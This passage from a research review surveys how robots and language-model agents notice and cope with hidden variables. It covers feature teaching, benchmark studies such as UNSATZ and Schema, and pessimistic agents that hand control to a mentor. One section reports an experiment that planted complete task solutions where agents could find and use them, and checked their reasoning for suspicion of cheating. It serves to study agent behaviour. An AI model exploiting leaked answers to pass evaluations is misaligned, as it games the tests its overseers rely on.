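Once its confidence is low, a robot can ask the person to teach it. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, introduce feature traces, in which a person moves the robot from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach it to avoid a laptop, they start with the arm above the laptop and move it away. A neural network then learns a feature value φ for every state, using

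P(the earlier state has the higher value) = exp(φ(earlier)) / [exp(φ(earlier)) + exp(φ(later))]

Each state in a trace should have a higher value than every later one, so a trace of 39 states, the average length in the experiments, provides 741 comparisons. The robot then uses the original correction to decide how much weight to give the new feature.

In three tasks with a real robot arm, this method came closer to the true reward than learning everything from demonstrations, even though the demonstrations contained more data. In a simulator, 12 people taught three features with ten traces each, and the results were not significantly worse than an expert's. All 12 had a technical background. The researchers told them which features to teach, so the study didn't test whether people can work out for themselves what they want the robot to know.

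*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach by letting people teach each feature separately before they demonstrate the whole task. But explicit teaching may not always be necessary. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) compared a robot that had no preset features with one that used feature teaching. The robot with no preset features did better whenever a feature was missing, even though the simulated human first gave the other robot ten demonstrations of each missing feature.

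A trace can also be ambiguous. If a cup stands next to the laptop, moving the arm away from one also moves it away from the other. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), the person keeps the robot's path fixed and moves the laptop instead. Because nothing else changes, only the laptop can explain why the path has become acceptable. In a test with a cup beside the laptop, no model learned from robot movements that the laptop was what mattered, but one of the three new models learned it from changes to the scene. Ngui and colleagues produced all the traces themselves, so they don't yet know how well other people would do.

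These methods can only teach the robot features that it can calculate from what it already records. If someone moved the delivery robot from a wet patch to a dry one, it would learn to avoid that part of the lobby and would keep avoiding it after the floor had dried.

### When the person is wrong or doesn't know

An adviser who makes mistakes can give conflicting advice even when the agent's model isn't missing a variable. If someone gives the right advice 95% of the time, ten pieces of advice about the same choice in the same situation will include at least one contradiction about 40% of the time. The agent that Innes and Lascarides designed would then ask what had changed, and a person trying to help could always name some difference, even if it had nothing to do with the conflict.

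Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Yield*, study an agent that can accept a correction, reject it, check it or ask the speaker about it. In one simulated household, a speaker says that a saltshaker is in a certain cabinet. The agent gives this a 50% chance of being true, so accepting or rejecting it carries an expected penalty of 0.5. The penalty is 0.25 for asking and 0.10 for looking, so the agent opens the cabinet, finds only a bottle and a plate, and rejects the claim. A version that also knew where objects are usually kept made four mistakes in 308 test scenarios. It needed fewer checks and questions than a version that gave every claim a 50% chance of being true.

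This agent already has variables for saltshakers and cabinets, whereas the delivery robot has no way to check whether a floor is wet. But it could record what the caretaker says as a new variable and test whether it predicts slips. If the robot slips on 70% of wet crossings and 10% of dry ones, the floor is wet half the time, and the caretaker is right nine times out of ten, the robot will slip on 64% of the crossings the caretaker calls wet and 16% of those they call dry. That difference is easy to detect, so the answers can be useful even if some are wrong. The same test would show that an irrelevant answer, such as the colour of the caretaker's shirt, doesn't predict slips.

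Some methods don't require the person to name the variable. The tests based on orders and corrections only require the person's behaviour to depend on it, so they might detect that someone feels uncomfortable near the robot even if that person couldn't say why. Teaching the robot such a variable is harder because, as Bobu and colleagues note, people may not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort.

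If the person doesn't know about the variable either, most of these methods give no warning. An expert who is unaware of wet floors gives the same advice on wet and dry ones, so no conflict arises. The expert also compares the robot with a policy that ignores wetness, and sees nothing to correct. Because the expert's orders and corrections don't depend on whether the floor is wet, the robot can explain them all, just as it could if its model were complete.

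A supervisor who sees the robot slip can mark that crossing as a failure without knowing the cause. This shows that something is wrong, but adds little if the robot already records its slips. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* gives the example of a farmer whose barley is deformed despite good seed and fertiliser. A neighbour explains that a fungus spreads in hot weather, which the farmer would be unlikely to discover just by continuing to plant. If the neighbour had never heard of the fungus, the two could only compare their fields and seasons to see what the bad harvests had in common.

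## Do language-model agents notice hidden variables?

A language model might think of wet floors without asking the caretaker, because its training text includes many accounts of people slipping on them. The systems described earlier used language models only to name variables. A language-model agent also chooses actions and receives the results, so researchers can test whether it discovers a hidden variable by itself.

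Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *UNSATZ*, gave nine such agents 80 simulated systems to investigate, from 20 areas such as ecology, chemistry and mechanics. A generator wrote new equations for each system, so the agents could not have learned them in training. Most of the systems change over time according to

rate of change of x = f(x, z, u)

rate of change of z = g(x, z, u)

readings = h(x, z) + noise

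Here x stands for the quantities the agent can set or disturb, z for latent states, and u for external settings such as a feed rate. The agent sees only the readings and has to work out f, g, h and the number of latent states.

In one system, the readings are the sizes of two populations in a laboratory ecosystem. Each population lives on its own hidden resource, which the other population depletes, so the two compete without affecting each other directly. The agent had a budget of 243 units for experiments. An ordinary run used 2 units, a sudden addition to one population used 6, and holding a population at a fixed size used 8. An assay, which gives the exact value of one latent state at one moment, used 15. Requesting an assay of a third latent state also used 15 units but returned nothing, so the agent could infer that there were only two.

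The agent writes its model as a short program, and separate software fits the coefficients. Ji and colleagues then test the final program on experiments the agent never saw, including extreme starting conditions, new interventions and runs up to ten times as long as normal. In a system without randomness, the agent succeeds if the program's error stays below a tenth of the system's variation even in the hardest group of tests.

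### Why noticing was not the main obstacle

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 systems and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. The other seven agents solved between 17 and 24. Excluding networks, whose variables are all measured, agents succeeded in 71% of attempts at deterministic dynamical systems without a latent state. The rate was 23% with at least one latent state and 12% with two or three.

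This looks like evidence that agents overlook hidden variables, but the two groups also contain different kinds of system. The counts that Ji and colleagues report make it possible to separate them:

| Kind of system | Solved, no latent state | Solved, with latent states |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with delays or spatial fields | 95 of 117 attempts | 24 of 27 attempts |
| Other differential equations and step-by-step updates | 1 of 18 attempts | 19 of 162 attempts |
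| Both | 96 of 135 attempts | 43 of 189 attempts |

Within each kind of system, agents did no worse when there were latent states. The comparison is rough because two of the groups contain only two or three systems, but most of the gap between 71% and 23% seems to come from the kind of system.

Ji and colleagues looked more closely at the 162 attempts in the table, which cover 18 systems. Agents bought an assay in 122 attempts, and in 76 they asked for one latent state too many and so could learn the exact number. The final model had the right number of latent states in 69 attempts. Agents solved about 12% of attempts whether the final model had the right number (8 of 69) or not (11 of 93).

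Ji and colleagues then gave four of the agents the same 18 systems with every latent state recorded as an extra reading. Successes rose from 8 to 17 of 72 attempts. The agents succeeded in ten cases where they had failed before and failed in only one where they had succeeded, so hiding the states made the task harder. But they still failed in 55 attempts with no states hidden.

Lack of data doesn't explain most failures either. In 268 of the 490 failed attempts across all 80 systems, the correct equations passed the tests when the software fitted their coefficients to data from the agent's own experiments. Ji and colleagues also fitted agents' equations to other agents' data. On systems that GPT-6 Astra had solved, its equations passed in 193 of 210 cases when fitted to data from an agent that had failed, while the failing agents' equations passed in only 11 of 197 when fitted to GPT-6 Astra's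 data.

Agents mostly made mistakes in the equations for how variables affect one another. In one network of twelve measured variables, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash both found all 16 arrows of the true causal graph. GPT-6 Astra modeled influences that level off as the difference between two variables grows, and its error was 0.094, just under the limit of 0.1. DeepSeek modeled the influences as straight lines, and its error was 0.97. DeepSeek's model had a wrong equation rather than a missing variable.

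In the ecosystem, GPT-6 Astra used 105 of its 243 units on seven assays, which established that there were exactly two latent states. It compared models with one and two resources as its data accumulated, then submitted a model with an error of 0.091. The model was still wrong about which population depletes which resource. The tests allow such mistakes because they measure predictions. Of the 230 successful programs, 25 had the wrong number of latent states, so an agent can predict well with too many or too few variables, at least in the conditions the tests cover.

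### Inventing latent states

Agents also made the opposite error of adding latent states that explained nothing important. Some systems include one or two readings that are only noise or a delayed or distorted copy of another reading. Agents were warned in the instructions that some readings may be uninformative, but they still tried to predict at least one uninformative reading in 115 of the 127 final models for these systems.

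In another ecosystem, the third reading was the size of the second population two measurements earlier. DeepSeek submitted four models, and every latent state in them reproduced this delayed copy. None represented the resources that the populations lived on. Similarly, if a faulty display repeated the delivery robot's load reading a few seconds late, the robot might add a hidden quantity that predicts the display perfectly but has nothing to do with slipping. Such variables can crowd out useful ones, because a program in UNSATZ may have at most 16 fitted coefficients.

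DeepSeek's revisions made its model fit the data better but predict worse. From the first model to the last, error on the experiments it ran fell by 76%, while error on the hidden tests rose from 0.29 to 126. The last model had lost a term that kept the second population from growing without limit, and none of the experiments was extreme enough to reveal this. Across all the agents, the final model predicted worse than an earlier one in 235 of the 510 attempts that included more than one submission. Ji and colleagues recommend testing a model under conditions where it could fail, rather than those it was fitted to.

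### When nothing suggests looking

UNSATZ gives agents strong hints that something is hidden. The instructions for the first ecosystem mention that resource conditions may affect the dynamics. The list of experiments includes readings of latent states, and the language agents use to write their models has a keyword for declaring them. This would be like giving the delivery robot a price list with an entry for "hidden property of the floor, number 1". A robot in an ordinary lobby would have no such list, so the results only show what agents do once they have a reason to look for hidden variables.

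Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, studied how agents respond to useful information they have no reason to expect. They put a complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to come across it. In Terminal-Bench (tasks in a computer terminal) and SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software), the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld (everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as sending messages), the agent could get the solution by running a command, which was listed with the description "returns the complete solution to this task".

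The table shows how often three language models saw the solution and how often they did anything with it, such as opening the file or running the command.

| Benchmark | gpt-oss-120b: saw / used | GLM-4.7: saw / used | Command A Reasoning: saw / used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81% / 37% | 79% / 50% | 80% / 50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 98% / 17% | 53% / 6% | 94% / 15% |
| AppWorld | 98% / 0.5% | 100% / 0.3% | 91% / 6% |

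The solutions therefore helped less than one might expect. They raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate from 44.5% to 55.9% on Terminal-Bench, but only from 45.9% to 46.9% on SWE-Bench Verified.

Engländer and colleagues checked whether the agents were avoiding the solution because they suspected a trap or thought using it would be cheating. They had a language model classify the written reasoning of gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 in attempts where the agent saw the solution but didn't use it. The classifier found no cases of suspicion. The agent said it preferred its own approach in at most 5% of these attempts on any benchmark. On SWE-Bench Verified, more than 96% of the attempts didn't mention the solution. This is fairly good evidence that the agents weren't avoiding the solution, although written reasoning may leave out some of what influences a model's choices.

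The agents were able to use the solutions. When the instructions told gpt-oss-120b to find and run the file, it succeeded in 82% of the Terminal-Bench tasks. When the file first appeared, a message asking the model to reflect on what it had just seen raised the share of attempts in which it used the file from 37% to 53%.

gpt-oss-120b also used the solution more often when it reasoned more, in 37% of its Terminal-Bench attempts at the highest reasoning setting compared with 11% at the lowest. Adding a tool for editing files raised the success rate on SWE-Bench Verified but reduced the use of the solution from 17% to 11%, possibly because the agent started editing before it had looked around. With the plainest instructions, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 23% of its Terminal-Bench attempts, compared with the 37% in the table when it was told to investigate every file it found. The instructions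 to investigate also gave the best results on the original tasks, which contained no solution. Three attempts to train agents to use unexpected information all failed.

All three models are much weaker than the leading models in UNSATZ, so current agents may well do better. But greater ability doesn't automatically solve the problem. GLM-4.7 completed 63% of the original AppWorld tasks and gpt-oss-120b completed 40%, yet GLM-4.7 used the solution command slightly less often.

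The agent can see a solution file, so the file is also not a hidden variable. It is more like the shine on a wet floor, which a robot's camera may record without the robot acting on it. Neither study covers the hardest case, in which an agent's model works fairly well, nothing visible points to the missing variable, and nobody has suggested looking for one.

### Writing the model as a program

One way to make an agent respond to surprises is to have it state its predictions in advance and compare them automatically with what happens. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, built software that does this for agents in unfamiliar games. The language model writes its understanding of the game as a program P, which takes the form

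(predicted observation, new internal state) = P(internal state, observation, action)

The internal state stores the information about the past that the program needs, so the agent can use it to represent something the screen doesn't show. Before relying on a program, the agent can replay its entire history and get a list of the steps the program predicts wrongly. It can also search within the program for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. When the agent carries out a plan, Schema compares each result with the prediction and cancels the rest of the plan at the first mismatch.

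In one game, for example, the agent carries an orange key over a tile that turns the key blue. The agent's program has no rule for this tile, so it predicts that the key will stay orange. A replay of the 139 recorded steps shows the agent that its program correctly predicts every step except this one. After the agent adds a rule for the tile, the program correctly predicts all 139.

Checking the whole history also prevents a repair from breaking something that already worked. Without this check, one agent changed its program to better fit the current level of a game, and the share of its history that the program explained fell from 97.7% to 65.2%.

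Zeng and colleagues measured the contribution of each part with Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten longest of 25 public games in ARC-AGI-3. Agents in this benchmark are not told the rules or goals. The score depends on how many levels an agent completes and how many actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time. An agent that needs twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the credit for that level, and later levels count more.

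| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete Schema | 72.9% |
| No check against the history | 62.3% |
| No search for plans | 59.2% |
| Notes in ordinary language instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No check while carrying out a plan | 52.4% |

The check during a plan made the largest difference. In one game, an agent without this check assumed it could reuse refuelling stations, although each works only once. Its model was missing a variable for whether a station had been used. The agent took 42 more actions after its first wrong prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy. Over the ten games, 58% of the actions without this check came after a wrong prediction within the same plan. These results come from one model and ten games, so the order of the smaller differences may not be reliable.

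Schema would need changes to work in the lobby. Its games have fixed rules, so a single wrong prediction shows that the program is incomplete. But the delivery robot sometimes slips even on a dry floor, so a program that predicts one definite outcome would keep failing even if it included wetness. The agent could make such a program fit its history by listing the crossings that ended in a slip, but the list would not help it predict the next slip. Schema would have to check probabilities instead, and would then face the same difficulties as the tests on the robot's history.

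### Scores in unfamiliar environments

Across all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% with Schema and 58.7% in Anthropic's coding tool. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 86.1% with Schema and 45.4% in the coding tool.

Models have also improved quickly without Schema. Zeng and colleagues list scores on games that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, does not publish. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, scored 0.2%, Claude Opus 5, released in July, scored 30.2%, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 62.7%. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in a set-up with an adapter for OpenAI's models.

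In DiG-bench, another benchmark, agents play text games with hidden rules and a limited number of lives. Claude Opus 5 had the best result its creators reported without special software, winning 71.4% of the 70 games and 40% of those in the two hardest groups. At least one person solved each game on a first attempt. On the 21 public games, GPT-6 Astra at its medium reasoning setting won 11 games and lost 96 lives without Schema, and won 19 games and lost 34 lives with it. At the highest setting, it won 19 games without Schema and all 21 with it.

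MazeBench tests whether an agent can keep using what it learns over a much longer period. It has 256 connected rooms and 100 gems to collect. In 36 hours, GPT-6 Astra with Schema collected 33 gems, slightly more than the median of 29 for the 50 best human players. When compared at the same number of actions, the model had 30 gems with Schema and 23 in OpenAI's coding tool. With Schema, it learned early that the player keeps sliding on ice. About 25,000 actions later, it used this rule to plan a 38-step route through a new room with no wrong predictions.

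These scores show that leading agents are now good at learning unknown rules. But an agent in these games knows from the start that it doesn't know the rules, so a high score is weaker evidence that it would question a model it already trusted.

### Proposing models and choosing between them

*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a different design, which handles chance directly by combining a language model with Bayesian statistics. The agent keeps a weighted collection of candidate models, each with its own variables and equations. If its best model predicts a new experiment badly or doesn't fit the data collected so far, the agent asks the language model for new candidates, which can contain new latent states. This is a predictive check like those described earlier, followed by an attempted repair.

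The agent must then decide whether a new variable is worth having. In the simpler version of the method, with equal starting weights, it uses

weight of a model ∝ probability of the data at the best fit × n^(−k/2)

where n is the number of observations and k the number of fitted parameters. Suppose the delivery robot compares a fixed success rate with a model in which success also depends on the outcome of the last crossing. On the floor that usually keeps its condition, the second model typically makes a record of 100 crossings about 90 times as probable. It has one more parameter, so the formula divides its advantage by √100 = 10. The robot ends up favouring it by about nine to one.

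The agent also chooses its own experiments. Ideally, it would pick the one whose outcome gives the most information about which model is right:

I(model; outcome | data so far)

Suppose the robot still considers both models equally likely. If it crosses right after a slip, the first model predicts success with probability 0.60 and the second with probability 0.42, so the outcome provides about 0.024 bits of information on average about which model is right. Crossing right after a success provides about 0.012 bits, because the predictions are closer together (0.60 and 0.72). If the robot waits until the last crossing no longer provides any information about the floor, both models predict 0.60, so the outcome can't help it choose between them. Murphy's agent instead uses a simpler measure of how much the models' predictions differ.

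Murphy tested the agent on three kinds of problem. In the first, it had to find the formula for the speed of a chemical reaction from 25 experiments. It needed fewer experiments than an earlier system that combines a language model with a search over formulas.

The second problem used a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes, which models each person's body with 13 hidden variables. The agent saw noisy measurements of glucose and insulin. After two initial experiments, it could choose four more with meals and insulin doses. For one patient, it had settled on a model with six state variables after three experiments. Its additions included a memory for the lasting effect of insulin and a delay in the glucose sensor. The agent predicted glucose more accurately than standard statistical models and than a language model that predicted directly from the data.

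The third problem is a set of simulated nerve cells. Each cell's voltage depends on ion channels that open and close partly at random, and the agent can't observe them. Murphy compared four versions of the agent with the same candidate models and data. Two versions treated the hidden channels as random and two treated them as deterministic. In each pair, one version used the simple weights above and the other calculated the weights more thoroughly. The versions with random channels predicted much better with either kind of weights. In one cell, the error after ten experiments was 0.38 for random channels with the thorough weights and 7.41 for deterministic channels with the simple ones.

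Murphy also gave the agent's experiments to a language model and asked it to predict new results without writing a model. It did worse than all four versions of the agent, so the agent's advantage came from more than its choice of experiments. But the agent also used a lot of computation to fit and simulate its models, and Murphy notes that the comparison doesn't control for this.

In the lobby, the weak point would be the check that triggers new candidate models. Like other predictive checks, it could miss the wet floor if it didn't test for patterns over time, and the robot would then never request a model that includes wetness.

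The new candidates may not include the right one either. In one chemistry problem, the true speed is proportional to a power of a concentration, so it keeps rising with concentration. After 15 experiments, Murphy's agent had chosen a formula in which the speed levels off, and its error was 0.115, more than twice the limit for success. The earlier system found a formula close to the true one, with an error of 0.018. In another problem, Murphy's agent passed with an error of 0.033, although its formula included three factors that have no effect in the true law.

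## How should an agent act before it knows what is missing?

An agent that maximises expected reward multiplies the value of each outcome in its model by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. A possibility outside the model contributes nothing to this sum, however bad it would be. In the dry building, the delivery robot values crossing the lobby at 0.8 and the detour at 0.1, so it crosses. It would assign the same values, and cross, on the first morning that a caretaker mops.

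An alarm may come too late if a mistake can't be undone. The cumulative-sum test described earlier typically takes about seven wet crossings to detect the change. If any slip would send the robot down a flight of stairs, its chance of making seven wet crossings without falling is 0.3⁷, or about 1 in 4,600.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) uses a simple problem to show why no rule can work without further assumptions. An agent must choose between two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which beforehand. Most learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can always recover from a mistake. Researchers who allow permanent mistakes have to assume something else, such as a mentor who knows what is safe.

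### Planning for the worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent that plans for the worst of several plausible world models. The agent gives every model on its list a probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then selects the most probable model, the next most probable and so on, until the selected models cover more than a share β of its belief. Its policy is

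argmax over policies of [min over selected models of expected reward]

An agent like this avoids anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor. At each step, the agent randomly draws a world model and a model of the mentor's behaviour from its beliefs, and uses them to calculate how much reward the mentor would earn. The mentor chooses the next action if this reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero, the lowest possible.

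Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability that it hands control to the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives a reward of ½, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

Their safety theorem concerns any event E that the agent could recognise from its history with a limited amount of computation. With probability at least

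1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

the agent never causes E for the first time, so only the mentor can. Here w is the initial probability of the true environment, and c depends on E. The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it.

The proof relies on the agent's list containing a copy of the true environment that is identical until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. No observation can distinguish the copy from the original before E happens, so the copy's probability stays a fixed fraction c of the original's. If β is high enough, the agent always selects the copy, so the worst-case value of causing E is zero. The agent therefore does something else or hands over to the mentor.

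The required β can be very close to 1. If w is 0.1 and c is 0.01, a β of 0.95 guarantees nothing, because the formula gives a negative number. Limiting the risk to 5% requires a β of 0.99995. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor act alone at first would raise the probability of the true environment before the agent takes over.

### When the true environment is not on the list

All these results assume that the agent's list includes the true environment, and pessimism may not help if it doesn't. Suppose the floor is wet half the time, its condition varies independently between crossings, and the robot's models differ only in their fixed success rate. After 600 successes in 1,000 crossings, the models that hold 95% of the robot's belief have success rates between about 0.57 and 0.63. Under the worst of these models, crossing is worth 0.14, which still beats the detour's 0.1. The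 pessimistic robot therefore crosses even when the floor is wet and the true value of crossing is −0.4. More data would make the robot less cautious, because the range would narrow around 0.6.

Cohen and Hutter can avoid this by putting every environment that a program can simulate on the list, including those with wet floors, but then no real computer could run the agent.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, propose a simpler idealised agent whose safety depends less on the true environment being on the list. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models also allow a reward of −L, where L is large. Long experience of good rewards persuades the agent that familiar behaviour is safe. A new event, however, might set off a reward of −L forever. If the agent gives this a probability of p, the expected value of its future is at most

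1 × (1 − p) − L × p = 1 − (L + 1)p

The agent hands over to a mentor whenever this value is −1 or lower. With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of disaster is enough to trigger this.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent is never the first to cause an event E if L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a constant and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E. Each extra bit in that program therefore doubles the L required. Mentors also take over at random, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them. Over a long run of T steps, the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor on at most roughly T^(2/3) of them.

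The proof of the safety result requires only a list of environments rich enough to combine any past behaviour with a sudden disaster, so the result holds even if the true environment is not on the list. The performance result assumes that the true environment is listed, because its bound grows without limit as the probability of that environment approaches zero. An agent with an incomplete list might therefore keep handing over to its mentor forever, which is a much better failure than a disaster.

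Whether an event counts as new depends on what the agent records. If the robot has crossed the lobby a thousand times, another crossing with the same readings isn't new, even if the floor is wet for the first time. An uneventful moment can also count as new if it has a short description, as step number 2²⁰ does.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel began developing infra-Bayesianism in 2020 specifically for agents that cannot describe their whole environment. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, which lets it specify some things and leave others open. The agent chooses the policy with the highest value of

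Σ over hypotheses H of P(H) × [min over distributions in H of expected reward]

The robot could hypothesize that every crossing of the lobby succeeds with a probability between 0.3 and 0.9, and that this probability may change between crossings for any reason. This hypothesis is true even though it doesn't mention wetness. If the robot is sure of it, it values crossing at −0.4 and takes the detour. More data wouldn't change that, because a thousand successes don't prove that the next crossing will be like the others. For Cohen and Hutter's agent, by contrast, the worst case improves as evidence eliminates models.

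Kosoy's *Imprecise multi-armed bandits* (2024) proves that an agent can learn to earn close to the best guaranteed reward in certain repeated choices of this kind. The guarantee requires one of the agent's hypotheses to be true, but that hypothesis can be incomplete. The drawback is that the robot earns 0.1 per trip from the detour when crossing would earn 0.2 on average. Someone also has to choose sets wide enough to include the effects of whatever is missing, yet narrow enough that some action is still worth taking.

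### Treating unfamiliar features as possibly bad

A reward function can also leave something out. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward function that a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants, and assume that the designer chose it with the training environment in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(k × R)

R is the true reward that an agent following the written function would earn in training, and k measures how good the designer is at choosing reward functions.

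In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target, preferably on dirt paths instead of grass. The training maps contain no lava, and the designer never thinks of it. The robot would behave the same way during training whatever value the reward function gave to lava, so the written function is no evidence of lava's true value. The robot remains as uncertain about that value as it was at the start.

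The robot then samples possible true reward functions and takes the path whose lowest total reward across the sample is highest. Suppose each step on lava could be worth anything from −1 to 1. The average is 0, so a robot that maximised expected reward would treat lava as neutral. A robot that plans for the worst case treats each step as a loss of 1 and walks around the lava if the detour loses less reward than crossing. The worst-case rule makes the robot cautious, and the robot uses the inference to determine where to apply that rule.

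In simulated maps, robots that used this method crossed lava much less often than robots that took the written reward literally. The method also helped when robots received only noisy sensor readings of the terrain.

This works without anyone foreseeing lava, but only if the robot records something that distinguishes lava from grass and dirt. The delivery robot would avoid a wet floor if its camera recorded an unfamiliar shine. But if the wet floor looked dry, the robot would give it the value it had learned for dry floors.

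### Asking before an irreversible action

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. The payoff of each action is the probability that it avoids a catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to maximise the product of its payoffs. This goal is demanding because small risks compound. An agent that runs a 0.1% risk at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for a thousand steps.

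They first prove a negative result. In the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor could always avoid one. The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The proof also needs an assumption called local generalisation, that advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

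|safety in s of the advice for s − safety in s of the advice for s′| ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

Here L is a constant that limits how quickly old advice becomes unsafe as situations become less similar.

The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to agents that also want to earn reward, in environments where some actions permanently rule out later options. The agent works out what it would do by default, then finds the most similar earlier situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor for help. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its default policy.

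Over T steps, the number of questions grows no faster than roughly

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The gap between the agent's total reward and the mentor's grows at about the same rate. As a share of all steps, both fall to zero, but they may do so very slowly. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps would require about 32,000 questions with one dimension and 530,000 with ten. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is barely better than asking every time when n is large, and suggest starting the agent with a set of existing data.

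They also assume that the agent observes the complete state and measures similarity perfectly, which rules out cases like the invisible wet floor. If two crossings have identical readings, the distance between them is zero, so local generalisation requires advice for one to be exactly as safe for the other. But a caretaker who can see that the floor is wet at only one crossing might give different advice for each.

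Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar problem with X-rays. If the risk of cancer jumped when a spot grew from 3 to 3.1 mm, local generalisation might fail if spots were described only by size. A better description would treat the two spots as very different. The agent doesn't need to construct this description, but it needs to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar, which is hard if it ignores the variable that makes the situation unfamiliar.

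### What happens when learned agents ask for help

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested trained agents in the video game CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so the agent learned to run right. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it and kept going. The agent was allowed to ask a second agent, which had been trained on such levels, what to do next.

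They first tried five rules that make the agent ask for help when it is unsure what to do. All five improved its results, but the agent rarely asked when it came to a coin in the middle of a level. It mostly asked after it had missed the coin and reached the right-hand wall. Anomaly detectors that used the screen or the agent's internal representation did better. But asking at random, equally often, clearly beat the five rules and did about as well as the detectors.

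To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask for help. The program given the screen requested help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The program given only the agent's internal representation requested help on 6.1% of steps when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often were.

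This suggests that the agent didn't represent the coin at all. In training, it could earn the full reward without knowing about coins, so it didn't need to represent them. It was therefore missing the one variable it needed to know when to ask. The screen still showed the coin, so a separate system could in principle have noticed it, but the anomaly detector that monitored the screen wasn't very good at this.

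*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) compared 23 ways of deciding when to ask an expert for help in 19 simulated environments. The agent had no access to the expert or the test conditions during training, so the researchers chose between strategies by simulating the test, with the trained agent as the expert and a deliberately undertrained copy as the agent needing help. No method was consistently best, and all did much worse than a strategy trained directly on the test conditions. Danesh and colleagues attribute the gap to the methods considering only simple strategies.

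### Avoiding places where predictions are unreliable

A robot without a mentor can at least avoid places where its model has failed. *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees* (Vemula, Oza and colleagues, 2020) introduced CMAX, a method that does this without correcting the model. If an action leads somewhere unexpected, CMAX heavily penalises that action in that state in all later plans. When there are too many states to treat separately, it also penalises similar actions in nearby states.

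CMAX guarantees that a robot will reach its goal if, wherever the robot ends up, there is still a route on which its model is correct. Vemula and colleagues tested CMAX on a real robot that had to lift an object heavier than its model assumed, and to move its arm with one joint not working. The robot worked around both problems without learning a new model.

CMAX assumes that an action always has the same result in the same state, so a chance slip on a dry floor in the lobby would permanently discourage the delivery robot from going that way. The guarantee would also no longer apply if every route included a place where the model was wrong. A later version, CMAX++, handles that case in repeated tasks by learning the value of the wrongly modelled actions from experience.

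CMAX also has to see a prediction fail before it can react. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, try to avoid unreliable predictions before the robot acts on them. They train a neural network to compress and reconstruct the states in the world model's training data. It reconstructs unfamiliar states badly, so its error indicates how far a predicted state is from that data. The planner then minimises

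cost of a plan = distance from the goal + w × sum of reconstruction errors

where w sets how strongly the robot avoids unfamiliar states.

Jing and Boularias tested this in three simulated tasks, using a world model trained on a deliberately small dataset. A robot arm had to match a goal image by pushing small particles, pushing a rope or moving a cloth. The table shows the average distance between the final and intended shapes over five scenes per task, so lower is better.

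| Task | w = 0 (ordinary planning) | w = 0.125 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.375 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.388 |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 | 1.168 | 1.297 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | 5.372 | 8.246 | 6.109 |

The main comparison uses the best w for each task, which reduces the distance by 7% for particles, 27% for rope and 42% for cloth. This probably overstates the benefit, because w was chosen and evaluated on the same scenes. A fixed w of 0.25 would also have helped in all three tasks, but five scenes are too few to show how reliable the improvement is. The cloth results also rise and fall irregularly as w increases, which suggests a lot of chance variation.

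### A choice on which the rules disagree

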